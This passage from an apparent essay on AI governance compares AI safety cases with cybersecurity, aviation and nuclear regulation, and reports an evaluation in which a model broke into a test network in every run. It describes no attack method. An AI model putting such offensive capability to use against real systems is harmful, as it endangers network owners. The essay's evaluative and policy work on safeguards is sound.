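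Nuclear and aviation history offers no good answer to this problem, but cybersecurity offers a better one. Touzet and colleagues describe how that field copes with poor data and with attackers who soon make old data obsolete. Security specialists often score a software flaw by how much damage an attacker could do with it, largely ignoring how likely an attack is. They also hire people to attack their systems. AISI wants similar evidence for AI, but notes that a failed attack is reassuring only if the attackers were skilled and had good reason to try hard. These methods show that people can regulate an adaptive danger without knowing its frequency, but attackers still often break into computer systems, so the result may not be as safe as a modern airliner.

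### What a safety case should rest on

Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. In older industries, engineers begin a safety case when they start designing a system and update it until the system is retired. AI safety cases are mostly arguments that a finished model is safe to release because tests have not revealed a serious problem. They contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because of careful engineering decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

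If this criticism is right, it also weakens the usual argument for adopting safety cases, which is that they have worked in other industries. That record is irrelevant if the AI version leaves out what made them work.

Feakins and colleagues want developers to record what they did at each stage to reduce a given danger, and who accepted the remaining risk. For biological weapons, a developer might first consider removing dangerous material from the training data, then train the model to refuse harmful requests, and then add further protection because such training is imperfect. None of these steps requires an accident record. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme similarly requires a documented check for every critical part.

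The critique therefore supports the counterpoint, because it bases safety cases more on documented decisions than on failure statistics. But it also exposes a weakness in the counterpoint. An AI developer often cannot say how much safer a change in training has made a model, whereas an aircraft designer usually knows how much strength a thicker panel adds, so a complete record of careful decisions about an AI model may still be poor evidence that they worked.

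The criticism is a little harsh on Buhl and colleagues, who also say developers should start a safety case during design and keep updating it after release. They expected the first AI safety cases to rely on what they call inability, meaning the model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Once a model is capable enough, its developer has to show that its safeguards work or that the model will not misuse its abilities. Methods for showing either were much less developed.

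AISI's results suggest that this change has already happened for hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-designed network in every run, so it is hard to argue that the model is too weak to do serious damage, even though the network had no defenders. Its safety in public use now depends much more on safeguards, and Ziosi and colleagues found little experience with those. The objection is therefore stronger now than when AISI wrote about missing theory and practice in 2024.

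### What nuclear comparisons are good for

Many people reject comparisons between AI and nuclear technology because the two are so different. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that make such comparisons, many of them about weapons and treaties. The differences Hatz found include how fast AI develops, the leading role of private companies, how hard software is to monitor, and the lack of agreement about the dangers.

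Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful without a close match. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, help people avoid approaches that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss because governments once took similar ones seriously. Even finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful. The works on domestic safety rules were among the more optimistic, and generally recommended adapting nuclear and aviation oversight to AI instead of copying it.

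She also passes on the warnings that history happened only once, so nobody can see how it would have gone under different rules, and that a single case is a weak basis for a general law. This is less of a problem for the counterpoint than for most historical arguments, because one good counterexample is enough to refute the general claim that regulators can never act usefully without failure statistics. Showing that licensing in steps would make AI safe would take far more than the example of reactors.

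The mistakes of early nuclear regulators may be easier to apply to AI than their successes, because the lessons depend less on physics. The AEC approved plants several times larger than any in operation, and it accepted the Fermi site before settling whether the site was suitable for the reactor. A regulator can make the same mistakes with AI by letting a company build systems far beyond existing experience, or publish a model's weights, before anyone has answered the main safety questions.
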